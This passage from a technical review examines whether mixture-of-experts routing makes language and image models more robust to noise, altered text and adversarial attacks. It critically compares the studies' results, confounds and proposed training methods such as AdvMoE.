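If the added signal in the four-block example is twice as strong as usual, the dense error is 1.5 and the misrouted expert's error is 3.7. These figures come from calculating the error directly, because the paper's closed formulas leave out part of it. Specialisation therefore protects against noise spread over irrelevant features, but it can make a targeted change more damaging.

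This example resembles top-1 routing. A model that runs eight experts per token would often lose only one or two of the right ones, so the damage should be smaller.

### Tests on language-model activations

Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on T5-small, an early language model from Google. They froze the model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its encoder's activations. For the MoE probe, they grouped features that tended to be active together and were similarly useful for the task. They trained one linear classifier per group, then a router to predict which classifier would have the lowest loss. The dense baselines were linear classifiers with three common penalties on large weights.

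They trained all the probes on clean activations and then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how many points each probe lost in accuracy, or in F1 score for CoLA.

| Dataset | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 10.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 10.3 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
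| AG News (topic) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The MoE probe lost the least on three datasets, but on AG News it lost more than every dense baseline and about twice as much as the best one. The appendix gives quite different figures for the same noise level. On AG News, lasso lost 31.7 points and the MoE probes lost 25.8 to 26.9, which reverses the order. The figures for the other datasets also differ, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also reports only the losses, so a probe could look robust because it started out less accurate.

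The results for altered text are less clear. After two swaps of neighbouring words, the lasso probe lost 23 points on CoLA and the MoE probes lost 11 to 18. But CoLA tests judgements of grammaticality, and swapping words can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. A smaller loss may mean that a probe failed to detect a real change. On MNLI, typos lowered the scores of both kinds of probe by about the same amount.

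In another test, Sun and colleagues split the feed-forward layers of the larger T5-base into 96 experts. Running 40 of them gave higher accuracy than the dense original on film reviews with swapped words or typos. This setup is closer to a real MoE language model, although the experts came from a dense model and weren't trained with a router.

Because features in real models don't divide neatly into blocks, Sun and colleagues also tested overlapping blocks. They added an irrelevant signal of increasing strength to every feature of a synthetic dataset.

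| Strength of overlap | Dense accuracy | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 70.3% |
| 0.3 | 59.9% | 69.9% |
| 1.0 | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The gap stayed between 9 and 10 points throughout, so the filter doesn't need perfectly separate blocks. Overlap should also make the right block harder to identify, but this test excludes that effect because the routed model always received the correct route.

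### From given routes to learned ones

Trained language models differ from these linear models. Their experts are nonlinear and read the token's whole vector, so they have to learn to ignore irrelevant features. The router reads the same noisy vector as the experts. Attention and dozens more layers then process the experts' output.

There is only weak evidence of block structure in language models. Sun and colleagues removed the smallest activations in Llama-2-7B, grouped similar features, and sorted the tokens by the group in which they were most active. Rough blocks appeared, most clearly in early layers, but sorting tokens this way tends to produce blocks even in unstructured data. Lasy and colleagues found that experts cover many unrelated subjects, which suggests that real routes match any such blocks only loosely.

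Some theory explains how a router could learn the right routes. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result by Chen and colleagues that, when inputs form clusters, the router can learn the cluster centres and divide the problem among small convolutional experts. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, after an initial stage in which experts specialise, one training step on the router is enough for it to send clustered data to suitable experts with high probability. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) studies soft routing, in which every expert runs. According to Sun and colleagues, it shows that experts learn the features first and the router then follows them. Sun and colleagues use this finding to argue that their own results also apply to joint training. The finding doesn't show that the learned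 router will choose correctly when inputs are noisy.

Most other theory on learned routing concerns how much data a model needs. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, prove that the error from limited data is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{K d_e+d_g}{n}$$

for $K$ experts with $d_e$ parameters each, a router with $d_g$ parameters and $n$ examples. For linear routers, this holds whether the model runs all the experts or only a few, because training still has to fit every expert. Sun and colleagues suggest that sparse models need less data than dense ones, but they compare an MoE with a single linear model, so the two positions can both be right.

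Two other papers simplify the router's part in training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the experts' progress as given while the router learns, because joint training is too entangled to analyse directly. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) bounds the error for a fixed pattern of routes, then extends the bound to every possible pattern. Neither analysis covers inputs that someone has altered.

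Similarity between experts near a routing boundary keeps the output stable, but a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that similar experts are also harder to tell apart in training. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error in recovering the individual experts from data that an MoE generated. If $\Delta$ is the smallest average difference between two experts and $K$ experts run at a time, the bound grows like $\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$. Halving $\Delta$ makes the bound 4 times larger with two active experts and 16,384 times larger with eight, though the true error may grow more slowly.

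Two papers give guarantees for altered inputs. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) combines the Lipschitz constants of the router and the experts into a bound on the change in output. The bound requires a smooth router, so it doesn't cover ordinary top-k routing. It is also loose when the router shifts weight between two experts that agree, because it allows for a large change in output when the shift would cause almost none.

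*CertMoE* (2026), which applies to MoE language models with learned routers, hides random tokens in many copies of a text and measures how often the router chooses each expert. Altered tokens matter only in copies where they remain visible, which limits how much these frequencies can change. If the router chooses each of the usual top $k$ experts more often than any expert outside a larger pool, by a margin of more than twice that limit, then with high probability altering the text can't bring in an expert from outside the pool. This guarantee covers which experts can run, but the answer can still change if the router chooses a different combination from the pool.

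## Measured robustness of mixture-of-experts and dense models

In the main tests on adversarial text, from 2024, MoE language models did better than comparable dense ones. MoE image classifiers also did better under attack and noise. But in the largest recent comparison, MoE language models were usually more sensitive than related dense models to small changes in a prompt's format. None of these experiments varied the architecture alone, and differences in training and size could explain most of the gaps.

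### Three pairs of language models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, compared MoE models with dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token. These are their three main pairs:

| MoE model | Experts per layer | Experts per token | Active parameters | Dense partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base | 32 | 1 | 220M | T5-base |
| MoLM-350M | 32 | 2 | 350M | Pythia-410M |
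| LlamaMoE-3B | 16 | 2 | 3B | OpenLlama-3B |

The main task was to judge how two sentences relate, as in MNLI. There are three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 33%. SNLI is the ordinary dataset, and SNLI-hard is its test set without the examples that a simple shortcut can solve. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool strong models.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on SNLI for the SNLI-hard test, and on SNLI and ANLI combined for the ANLI test. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the dense model's score first in each cell.

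| Pair | SNLI-hard | SNLI | ANLI | SNLI after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 / Switch | 80.2 / 82.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 48.3 / 50.4 | 90.1 / 91.1 |
| Pythia / MoLM | 77.4 / 81.2 | 89.2 / 90.4 | 45.5 / 48.1 | 87.8 / 89.1 |
| OpenLlama / LlamaMoE | 83.3 / 83.7 | 93.1 / 92.4 | 55.3 / 57.2 | 92.2 / 92.4 |

The MoE model did better than the dense model in all six comparisons on the hard tests, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. ANLI has only 3,200 test examples, so chance could produce a two-point gap between equally good models, but it is less likely to put the MoE model ahead in every comparison.

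These tests are adversarial in a limited sense, because people wrote ANLI to fool earlier models and nobody searched for inputs that would break the six models in the table. The results therefore concern difficult text and shortcuts, and an attacker who targets a particular MoE might cause many more errors.

### Whether the gain goes beyond ordinary accuracy

A better model usually does better on hard tests too. Chen and colleagues argue that the MoE models' robustness doesn't come only from their larger total size, because their lead over dense models was greater on the hard tests than on SNLI. After the same training, the three leads were 2.1, 2.6 and 2.0 points on ANLI and 1.0, 1.3 and 0.2 points on SNLI.

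This argument depends on how one measures the lead, because a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve. Switch made about 10% fewer errors than T5 on SNLI but only 4% fewer on ANLI, and MoLM made 10% and 5% fewer than Pythia. By this measure, these two MoE models had a smaller advantage on the adversarial data. Only LlamaMoE still had a larger one, with 4% fewer errors on ANLI compared with 2% fewer on SNLI.

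A larger dense model from the same family makes a better yardstick. Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B, which scored 90.1% on SNLI and 78.3% on SNLI-hard. A straight line through the two Pythia models predicts how a dense model with MoLM's SNLI accuracy would do on SNLI-hard:

$$77.4+\frac{78.3-77.4}{90.1-89.2}\,(90.4-89.2)\approx78.6$$

MoLM scored 81.2%, 2.6 points above the line through the two models. The same calculation predicts 47.0% on ANLI, where MoLM scored 48.1%. These results support the argument better than the raw gaps do, but two models give only a rough prediction.

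Even if MoLM is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts, the feed-forward experts may not be the reason. MoLM also routes its attention, running only a few of each layer's attention modules for each token, so it differs from Pythia in both its attention and its feed-forward layers.

The other pairs have confounds too. All three MoE models store more parameters than their partners. In half of its layers, Switch has 32 feed-forward networks where T5 has one. Chen and colleagues matched the pretraining data for Switch and T5, and roughly for MoLM and Pythia, but not for LlamaMoE and OpenLlama-3B. LlamaMoE was made by dividing the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-2-7B into experts and training the result further, while OpenLlama-3B is a separate and much smaller model. LlamaMoE's lead may therefore come from what LLaMA-2-7B had already learned. A fairer partner would be a dense model of about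 3 billion parameters, cut from LLaMA-2-7B and trained further on the same text as LlamaMoE.

### New styles and new domains

Chen and colleagues also tested robustness to distribution shift. They fine-tuned the models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then tested them on ten altered versions of the reviews. Two versions changed individual words, and eight paraphrased whole sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or poetry. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average over all ten versions.

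| Model | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Switch-base | 94.5 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| MoLM-350M | 94.4 | 89.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| OpenLlama-3B | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| LlamaMoE-3B | 96.6 | 91.1 |

Switch's lead over T5 doubled, from 0.7 points on the original reviews to 1.4 on the altered ones. MoLM's lead over Pythia-410M hardly changed, going from 2.0 to 2.4 points. In two other comparisons, the MoE trailed on the original reviews but led by less than half a point on the altered ones. MoLM went from 0.7 points below Pythia-1.4B to 0.4 above it, and LlamaMoE also overtook OpenLlama.

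A second set of tests covered more realistic shifts, such as training on one source of online comments and testing on others. The tasks were language inference, sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. Averaged over the three, Switch led T5 by 3.4 points on familiar data and 3.9 on unfamiliar data, while MoLM led Pythia by 2.7 and 2.5. The shift therefore barely changed the MoE models' lead. Chen and colleagues also tuned settings specific to MoE training and compared those settings partly by accuracy on unfamiliar data, which gave the MoE models an advantage.

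To explain the results on altered reviews, Chen and colleagues compared MoLM's routing on the original and altered text, using a measure based on how many tokens went to different experts. The difference was 26 in the first layer, 1,058 in the ninth and 18 in the last. It grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. They propose that the outer layers keep extracting the same core information while the middle layers adapt by using other experts.

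The measurements fit this account but don't test it. Different words in a review would change the routes whether or not the new routes were any better. The measure also appears to compare how many tokens each expert receives. If so, it would miss ten tokens moving from one expert to another while ten others move back, because the totals stay the same. That could explain why the difference in the first layer is tiny, even though first-layer routing in other models depends heavily on the exact token.

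Chen and colleagues see the routing changes as a reason for the robustness, whereas Puigcerver and colleagues take similar changes in V-MoE as a sign that neighbouring experts are interchangeable.

### False beliefs and harmful requests

Tests of truthfulness gave mixed results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, every MoE model that Chen and colleagues tested scored higher than the dense model it was compared with. MoLM-350M answered 3.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.8% for Pythia-410M, and LlamaMoE-3B answered 17.1% correctly, compared with 16.1% for OpenLlama-3B.

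TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the MoE models often did worse on it than their dense partners. When choosing the one correct answer from a list, MoLM-350M scored 21.5% and Pythia-410M 23.4%, but LlamaMoE-3B beat its dense partner by 25.1% to 23.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra parameters store more false beliefs as well as more facts. However, TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so gaps of two points could easily be chance. Most of the MoE models scored higher than their partners with a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers.

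To test how the models respond to harmful requests, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on general instructions and had three automatic judges rate their answers. The MoE models were about as safe as dense models of similar size, and their advantage was clearest in the smallest pair. Because the researchers had removed safety-related examples from the fine-tuning data, the test provides little evidence about how routing affects a model that has learned to refuse.

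### Image classifiers under attack

The comparison of image models by Puigcerver and colleagues is better controlled than any of the language comparisons above. V-MoE and its dense counterpart, a vision transformer (ViT), had the same backbone and the same pretraining on a private collection of 300 million images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, V-MoE misclassified 17.8% of unaltered images and ViT misclassified 19.3%.

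V-MoE still had a lower error rate than ViT over a wide range of attack strengths, against the 100-step attack, and after both models were adversarially trained. That training raised the error on unaltered images to 49.8% for V-MoE and 51.7% for ViT.

Puigcerver and colleagues describe V-MoE and ViT as using equal computation, but V-MoE runs two experts per image patch in half of its layers. They report 12.4 billion operations per image for V-MoE and 8.9 billion for ViT, so V-MoE used 39% more computation, in addition to having more parameters.

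A larger dense ViT was about as accurate as V-MoE on unaltered images and roughly matched it under attack. The dense model needed 17.9 billion operations per image, and V-MoE's advantage was that it needed 31% less computation.

Adding experts to V-MoE increases its total parameters but not its computation, since two experts still process each image patch. On the pretraining task, robustness improved up to 16 experts per layer and barely changed at 32. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. The benefit of extra parameters can therefore disappear when the model moves to another task.

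### Image classifiers under random noise

Sun and colleagues found a much larger advantage for an MoE on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted images. They compared a V-MoE with a larger dense ViT under Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy in percent at three of the benchmark's five noise levels.

| Images | ViT-L/16 | V-MoE-B/16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.33 | 84.82 | 0.49 |
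| Noise level 1 | 80.65 | 82.35 | 1.70 |
| Noise level 3 | 74.19 | 77.91 | 3.72 |
| Noise level 5 | 46.57 | 59.65 | 13.08 |

The two models are almost equally accurate on clean images, so ordinary accuracy can't explain a 13-point gap. The pattern also fits the theory that routing filters out noise, which predicts a larger benefit as noise increases.

But V-MoE received images 384 pixels wide, while ViT received images 224 pixels wide. With patches 16 pixels wide, V-MoE had 576 patches per image and ViT had 196. Any part of the picture also covered 2.9 times as many pixels for V-MoE. If the noise affects each pixel independently at the resolution the model receives, averaging over those pixels would make the noise about 1.7 times weaker for V-MoE than for ViT.

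The resolution also changes how the models compare in computation. Sun and colleagues note that V-MoE has only 37% as many active parameters, 114 million compared with 307 million. But it applies them to nearly three times as many patches, so the two models do roughly the same amount of computation per image.

The models also differ in backbone and training recipe. Both recipes alter the training images to make the model more robust, but in different ways, and such alterations can strongly affect how a classifier handles noise. The 13-point gap is real for these two models, but it can't be attributed to routing. Testing both at the same resolution would be an easy first check.

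### Prompt format in recent language models

The main recent test of MoE and dense language models from the same families suggests the opposite. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 50 open models respond to trivial changes in a prompt's format, such as writing "ANSWERS::" instead of "Answers:".

Their measure looks inside the prediction. It asks how much a group of words contributes jointly to the correct answer, beyond what its parts contribute separately. In its simplest form, the effect of a set of words $S$ is

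$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer when it can see only the words in $T$. The phrase "green hand", for example, means a beginner. If the log-odds are 3 with both words, 0.5 with "green" alone, 0.4 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither, the joint effect is 3 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0 = 2.1.

Qin and colleagues then compare each strong effect under two prompt formats:

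$$\frac{|I_S-I_S'|}{\tfrac12\bigl(|I_S|+|I_S'|\bigr)}$$

This is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it halves and 2 if it changes sign. A model's score is the average over many questions and pairs of formats, so a lower score means a more stable model. The table shows the scores of four instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Sensitivity |
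|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 1.7B | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 4B | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 3.3B | 30.5B | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 32B | 1.41 |

The MoE is less stable than the dense models closest to it in active parameters and in total parameters. If size alone determined stability, its stability would fall between theirs. The base versions of the MoE and the 4B model show a similar gap, at 1.64 and 1.57. The MoE was also less stable on MMLU, a broader set of exam questions.

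Qin and colleagues found the same order when they compared Qwen1.5-MoE with Qwen2.5-3B and OLMoE with OLMo-1B. They attribute the difference to routing, because changing the format may send the same words to different experts. They didn't report which experts the models used, so this explanation remains untested.

The result depends partly on which dense model the MoE is compared with. The instruction-tuned OLMoE scored 1.72, slightly better than the 1.74 of OLMo-2-1B, a dense model with about the same number of active parameters. The base version of Mixtral, an MoE with 13 billion active parameters, was more stable than the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the instruction-tuned versions were equally stable. Qin and colleagues attribute this exception to Mixtral's larger number of active parameters.

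Two dense models can also differ by more than Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B do. Qwen2-1.5B scored 1.48 and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.68, although they are the same size and come from successive generations of the same family. Training alone can therefore shift the score about twice as much as the MoE design appears to.

The score also doesn't measure accuracy. A model's internal effects can change a lot while its answer stays the same. Across all 50 models, higher scores tend to go with less consistent answers. But the comparison of matched pairs used only the internal score, and a difference of 0.1 doesn't show how many more answers would change.

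MoE and dense models also seemed to be sensitive to different types of change. Five of the six MoE models were more sensitive to changes in capitalization than to extra symbols, while nine of the ten dense models were more sensitive to extra symbols. Routing could plausibly explain this pattern, because changing a word's capitalization can change its tokens, and early routers respond strongly to a token's identity. However, most of the differences were small, and one MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did not fit the pattern.

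Qin and colleagues also report that MoE models were more sensitive to paraphrased and reordered instructions. Their open-ended experiments mainly used models from the Llama 2 family, so this may not hold for current MoE models.

### Typos, paraphrases and adversarial text

Tests with typos and paraphrases show how much recent dense models differ in robustness. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested three dense Qwen3 models, but not the MoE model from the same family, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful variant of each type of change.

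| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

Typos hurt the larger models slightly less, but extra characters such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks hurt the 8B model more than twice as much as the 4B model. An MoE that lost 8 points from the same extra characters would look much more robust than the 8B model but slightly less robust than the 4B model. Comparing an MoE with only one dense model can therefore mislead, even within one model family.

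Training can have a similarly large effect on robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. It found that typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by nearly nine times as much for Qwen2-7B, although both models are dense. The test used only one random set of typos in 500 requests, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference this large could easily hide an effect of architecture.

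Newer model families include more closely matched dense and MoE models. Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 each include a dense model with 27 billion parameters and an MoE with 35 billion in total and about 3 billion active. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the two Qwen 3.5 models each succeeded in 1 of 12 runs on the harder tasks, and the two Qwen 3.6 models each succeeded in 4 of 12. Twelve runs are too few to establish that the paired models are equally capable, and the tasks didn't test robustness. But pairs like these would be good candidates for testing robustness to typos and paraphrases.

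No published study appears to compare current MoE and dense models from the same family on distracting text or adversarial strings. The trained attackers discussed earlier almost always succeeded against both the MoE model GPT-OSS-20B and the dense model Llama-3.3-70B when neither had an added defence. These models come from different developers, and both success rates were so close to 100% that the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

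### An experiment that would isolate routing

In a small experiment, Sun and colleagues trained an MoE and a dense language model from scratch, both with 8 layers, 8 attention heads and the same width. Each MoE layer had one expert that always ran and four others, of which the router chose two. Each expert had an inner width of 1,024, and the dense feed-forward layer had a width of 5,120, equal to the five experts' combined width. Sun and colleagues compared the two models' losses on ordinary text but not on altered text.

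As in Wael's comparison, the experiment also needs a smaller dense model, here with a feed-forward width of 3,072. This equals the combined width of the three experts that run for each token:

| Model | Feed-forward width used per token | Total feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| MoE | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| Large dense | 5,120 | 5,120 |

An MoE could be compared with two dense models, one matching its active parameters and the other its total parameters. All three would have the same attention and tokenizer, and would train on the same text in the same order. If the MoE were more robust than both dense models, or less robust than both, neither active nor total parameters could easily explain the difference. If its robustness fell between theirs, size might be the whole explanation.

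Each design would need several training runs, because runs of the same design can also differ. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that this is practical at small scale. Across three runs, an MoE trained on ordinary Wikipedia text had an average perplexity of 35.5 on unaltered test text and 44.2 on attacked text. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.1, so the study could have detected a fairly small difference from a dense model, but it compared only MoE variants.

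The tests should cover typos, changes of format, paraphrases, distracting text and adversarial strings separately. Researchers should search for adversarial strings against each model with the same budget, since a string found on one model may not transfer to another. At accuracies near 50%, each test also needs about 5,000 examples for a two-point gap between two models to reach two standard errors.

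Ordinary accuracy would still differ between the three models. Training dense models of several sizes would give a curve of how robustness normally rises with ordinary accuracy. The two Pythia models show this relationship very roughly. The MoE's distance above or below the curve would measure its robustness better than its raw lead over a single dense model.

The test suggested earlier for V-MoE, which sends altered input through the experts chosen for the original input, could show whether changes in routing are responsible. If accuracy fell, the new routes had been helping, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The test works for alterations that keep the number of tokens the same, such as swapping two tokens. It wouldn't work directly for paraphrases, because their tokens don't line up with those of the original.

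Results from such small models might not hold for large ones, but training three large models from scratch would be expensive. It would be cheaper to take one dense model, copy its feed-forward layers to create the experts of an MoE, and train both versions further on the same text. They would then share most of their training history. However, the copied experts would start out identical and might remain unusually similar, which could make this MoE more stable than one trained from scratch.

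## Training methods and router designs meant to add robustness

Some training methods have made MoE image classifiers more accurate under attack, although the gains shrink as the attacks get stronger. New router designs have made routing in language models more stable under numerical noise, but tests of these designs didn't measure whether the models answered altered inputs better.

### Why a router complicates adversarial training

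Adversarial training alternates between finding small input changes that make the current model fail and training the model to withstand them. In an MoE, such a change can succeed by sending the input to unsuitable experts or by making the usual experts produce wrong outputs. The router and experts must also adapt to each other during training, because updating the router changes which inputs each expert receives, and updating an expert changes the vectors that reach routers in later layers.

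Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how routing affects robustness in ResNet-18, an image classifier without attention. They divided each layer's filters between two experts and let a router choose one. They first trained the model normally on CIFAR-10, then froze everything except the routers and trained those adversarially. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 37.6%. A dense model the size of a single route reached 47.7% after adversarial training.

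The next table, worked out from their figures, shows what happened to the attacked test images.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same experts at every layer | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| Different experts in at least one layer | 5.9% | 17.8% |

Images whose route changed failed 75% of the time, compared with 58% for images whose route stayed the same. But most of the failures were in the second group, so a stable router alone can't make the model robust. When Zhang and colleagues then trained the experts adversarially too, the model withstood more attacks, but its routes became easier to change.

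### Alternating between router and experts

Their method, AdvMoE, treats the routers' training as a problem nested inside the experts' training:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathcal L\bigl(\psi,\phi^*(\psi)\bigr),\qquad \phi^*(\psi)=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal L(\psi,\phi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the experts' parameters, $\phi$ is the routers' parameters, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that combines ordinary errors with the largest shift in predictions that a small input change can cause. The aim is to find experts that work well with the routers best suited to them. Finding the best routers after every update would take too long, so AdvMoE alternates single steps. It attacks one batch of images and updates only the routers, then attacks another batch and updates only the experts.

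The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for a larger network, Wide ResNet. All four models had adversarial training.

| Model | Billion operations per image | Clean images | 50-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.25 | 83.5 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Small dense | 1.31 | 82.2 | 50.7 | 44.1 |
| MoE, ordinary adversarial training | 1.75 | 77.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| MoE, AdvMoE | 1.75 | 84.3 | 55.7 | 45.9 |

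The MoE's experts come from the layers of the larger dense model, so the two have roughly the same total number of parameters. The smaller dense model is the size of one route through the MoE, so it roughly matches the MoE's active parameters. With ordinary adversarial training, the MoE was less robust than both dense models, and size can't easily explain that. AdvMoE fixed the problem, adding 4.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

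AdvMoE's lead over the full dense model is much less secure. It was 4.0 points under the 50-step attack but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. For ResNet-18, the lead fell from 1.7 points to 0.4, and on CIFAR-100 AdvMoE led by about 0.2 points or less under AutoAttack with both networks. AdvMoE beat the full dense model in nine of twelve combinations of network and dataset, but those results used the weaker attack. There is better evidence that AdvMoE roughly matched the dense model's robustness with a third of the computation per image.

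AdvMoE also needs about twice as much computation in training, because each step updates the model twice. The main comparison doesn't measure how much ordinary adversarial training would gain from the same extra computation. Robustness could also fall with ten experts instead of two, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger variety of routes that the routers must learn to protect.

The difficulty with ordinary adversarial training may not extend to transformers. Puigcerver and colleagues adversarially trained V-MoE, and it still outperformed its dense counterpart. When Zhang and colleagues applied AdvMoE to a small mixture-of-experts image transformer, accuracy under attack rose only from 44.6% to 45.9%.

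### When a single expert beats the whole model

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change to the architecture. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with individual blocks of layers replaced by MoE layers. Each MoE layer usually had four experts, all built like the original block. In ResNet-18, replacing only the last block worked best. With adversarial training, this improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Replacing two blocks didn't consistently help more and sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the MoE layers added little or no robustness.

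The strongest versions ran two experts per image, so they did more computation in that layer than the original network. This extra computation may explain some of the gain.

Pavlitska and colleagues also compared ways of balancing the experts. With the load-balancing loss from Switch Transformers, routing collapsed and most images went to very few experts. An alternative loss spread the images better:

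$$\mathcal L_{\text{entropy}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i\ln P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives expert $i$ over a batch. With eight experts, the loss is −2.08 if all have equal weight and 0 if one expert has all the weight. Under adversarial training, models trained with this loss were more robust in nearly every configuration.

Some experts in the collapsed models were still robust. Pavlitska and colleagues switched off the router and sent every image through the same expert. They compared five collapsed models with different numbers of experts, and in three of them, some individual experts withstood attacks better than the whole model. The best reached about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary ResNet-18.

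The researchers suggest that these experts became robust because the collapsed router gave them most of the adversarial training. This can't be the full explanation. If nearly every attacked image went to the robust experts, the whole model would do about as well as those experts did alone. Perhaps the attacks diverted images to weaker experts. It is also unclear whether the researchers computed new attacks for each single expert. Attacks aimed at the whole model would be less effective against one expert and make it look more robust than it is. On clean images, the learned router did better than any single expert.

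### Mixing a standard and a robust model

Adversarial training usually costs accuracy on clean inputs. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* tries to reduce this cost by averaging the predictions of a standard MoE, $F_S$, and a robust one, $F_R$:

$$F_D(x)=(1-\alpha)F_S(x)+\alpha F_R(x)$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each MoE has four complete ResNet-18 networks as experts and runs one of them per image. The robust MoE has an unusual training loss:

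$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(F_R(x+\delta),y\bigr)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_2(x+\delta),f_2(x)\bigr)$$

The term with $\ell$ is ordinary adversarial training. The other term uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to keep the predictions of the next-ranked expert, $f_2$, stable under the same change $\delta$. If an attack reroutes the image to $f_2$, that expert has already been trained to withstand it. In the paper's own comparison, this MoE had 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.2% for one trained with AdvMoE.

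Mixing the two models works only when the robust one is confident enough. Suppose the robust MoE has weight $\alpha = 0.7$ and an attack makes the standard MoE assign 100% probability to a wrong answer. If the robust MoE gives the right answer 80% and the wrong one 10%, the mixture gives them 56% and 37% and still picks the right answer. If the robust MoE's probabilities are instead 60% and 30%, the mixture's are 42% and 51%, so it picks the wrong one. In general, the robust MoE's probability for the right answer must exceed its probability for the wrong one by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is about 0.43 here.

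The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with $\alpha=0.7$ for both mixtures.

| Model | Clean images | 50-step attack | AutoAttack on the whole model | AutoAttack on the standard MoE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 92.1 | 52.5 | 14.3 | |
| Robust MoE | 77.8 | 69.1 | 54.4 | |
| Mixture of the two | 89.8 | 67.8 | 33.6 | 14.3 |
| Mixture after joint training | 92.3 | 74.6 | 54.6 | 45.6 |

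The simple mixture keeps most of the standard model's accuracy and, under the 50-step attack, appears to keep nearly all of the robust model's resistance. AutoAttack shows that much of this resistance isn't real. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowers clean accuracy to 83.3% and raises accuracy under the 50-step attack to 70.7%.

Joint training eases the trade-off by alternating between training the robust MoE to withstand attacks and updating both models to improve the mixture's accuracy on clean images. The jointly trained mixture did better than the simple mixture on every measure.

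Even AutoAttack seems to overestimate the robustness of these mixtures. An ideal attack on the whole mixture would do at least as much damage as one aimed only at the standard MoE, but the attack tested on the whole mixture did less. The jointly trained mixture can therefore withstand at most 45.6% of attacks of this size, not 54.6%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the corresponding figures are 28.8% and 52.9%. The 50-step attack also overestimates the robustness of the standard MoE, whose accuracy fell to 3% when the search targeted its experts instead of the whole model. Joint training probably did make the answers more robust, but by less than the headline figures imply. The mixture also has to run both MoE models for every image.

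### Routing with uncertain scores

Researchers have also tried to change how the router decides. Li and Wicker treat the router's scores as uncertain in a method called variational routing. Their main version works as follows:

1. The original router, with its weights frozen, computes the usual scores $s$ for a token.
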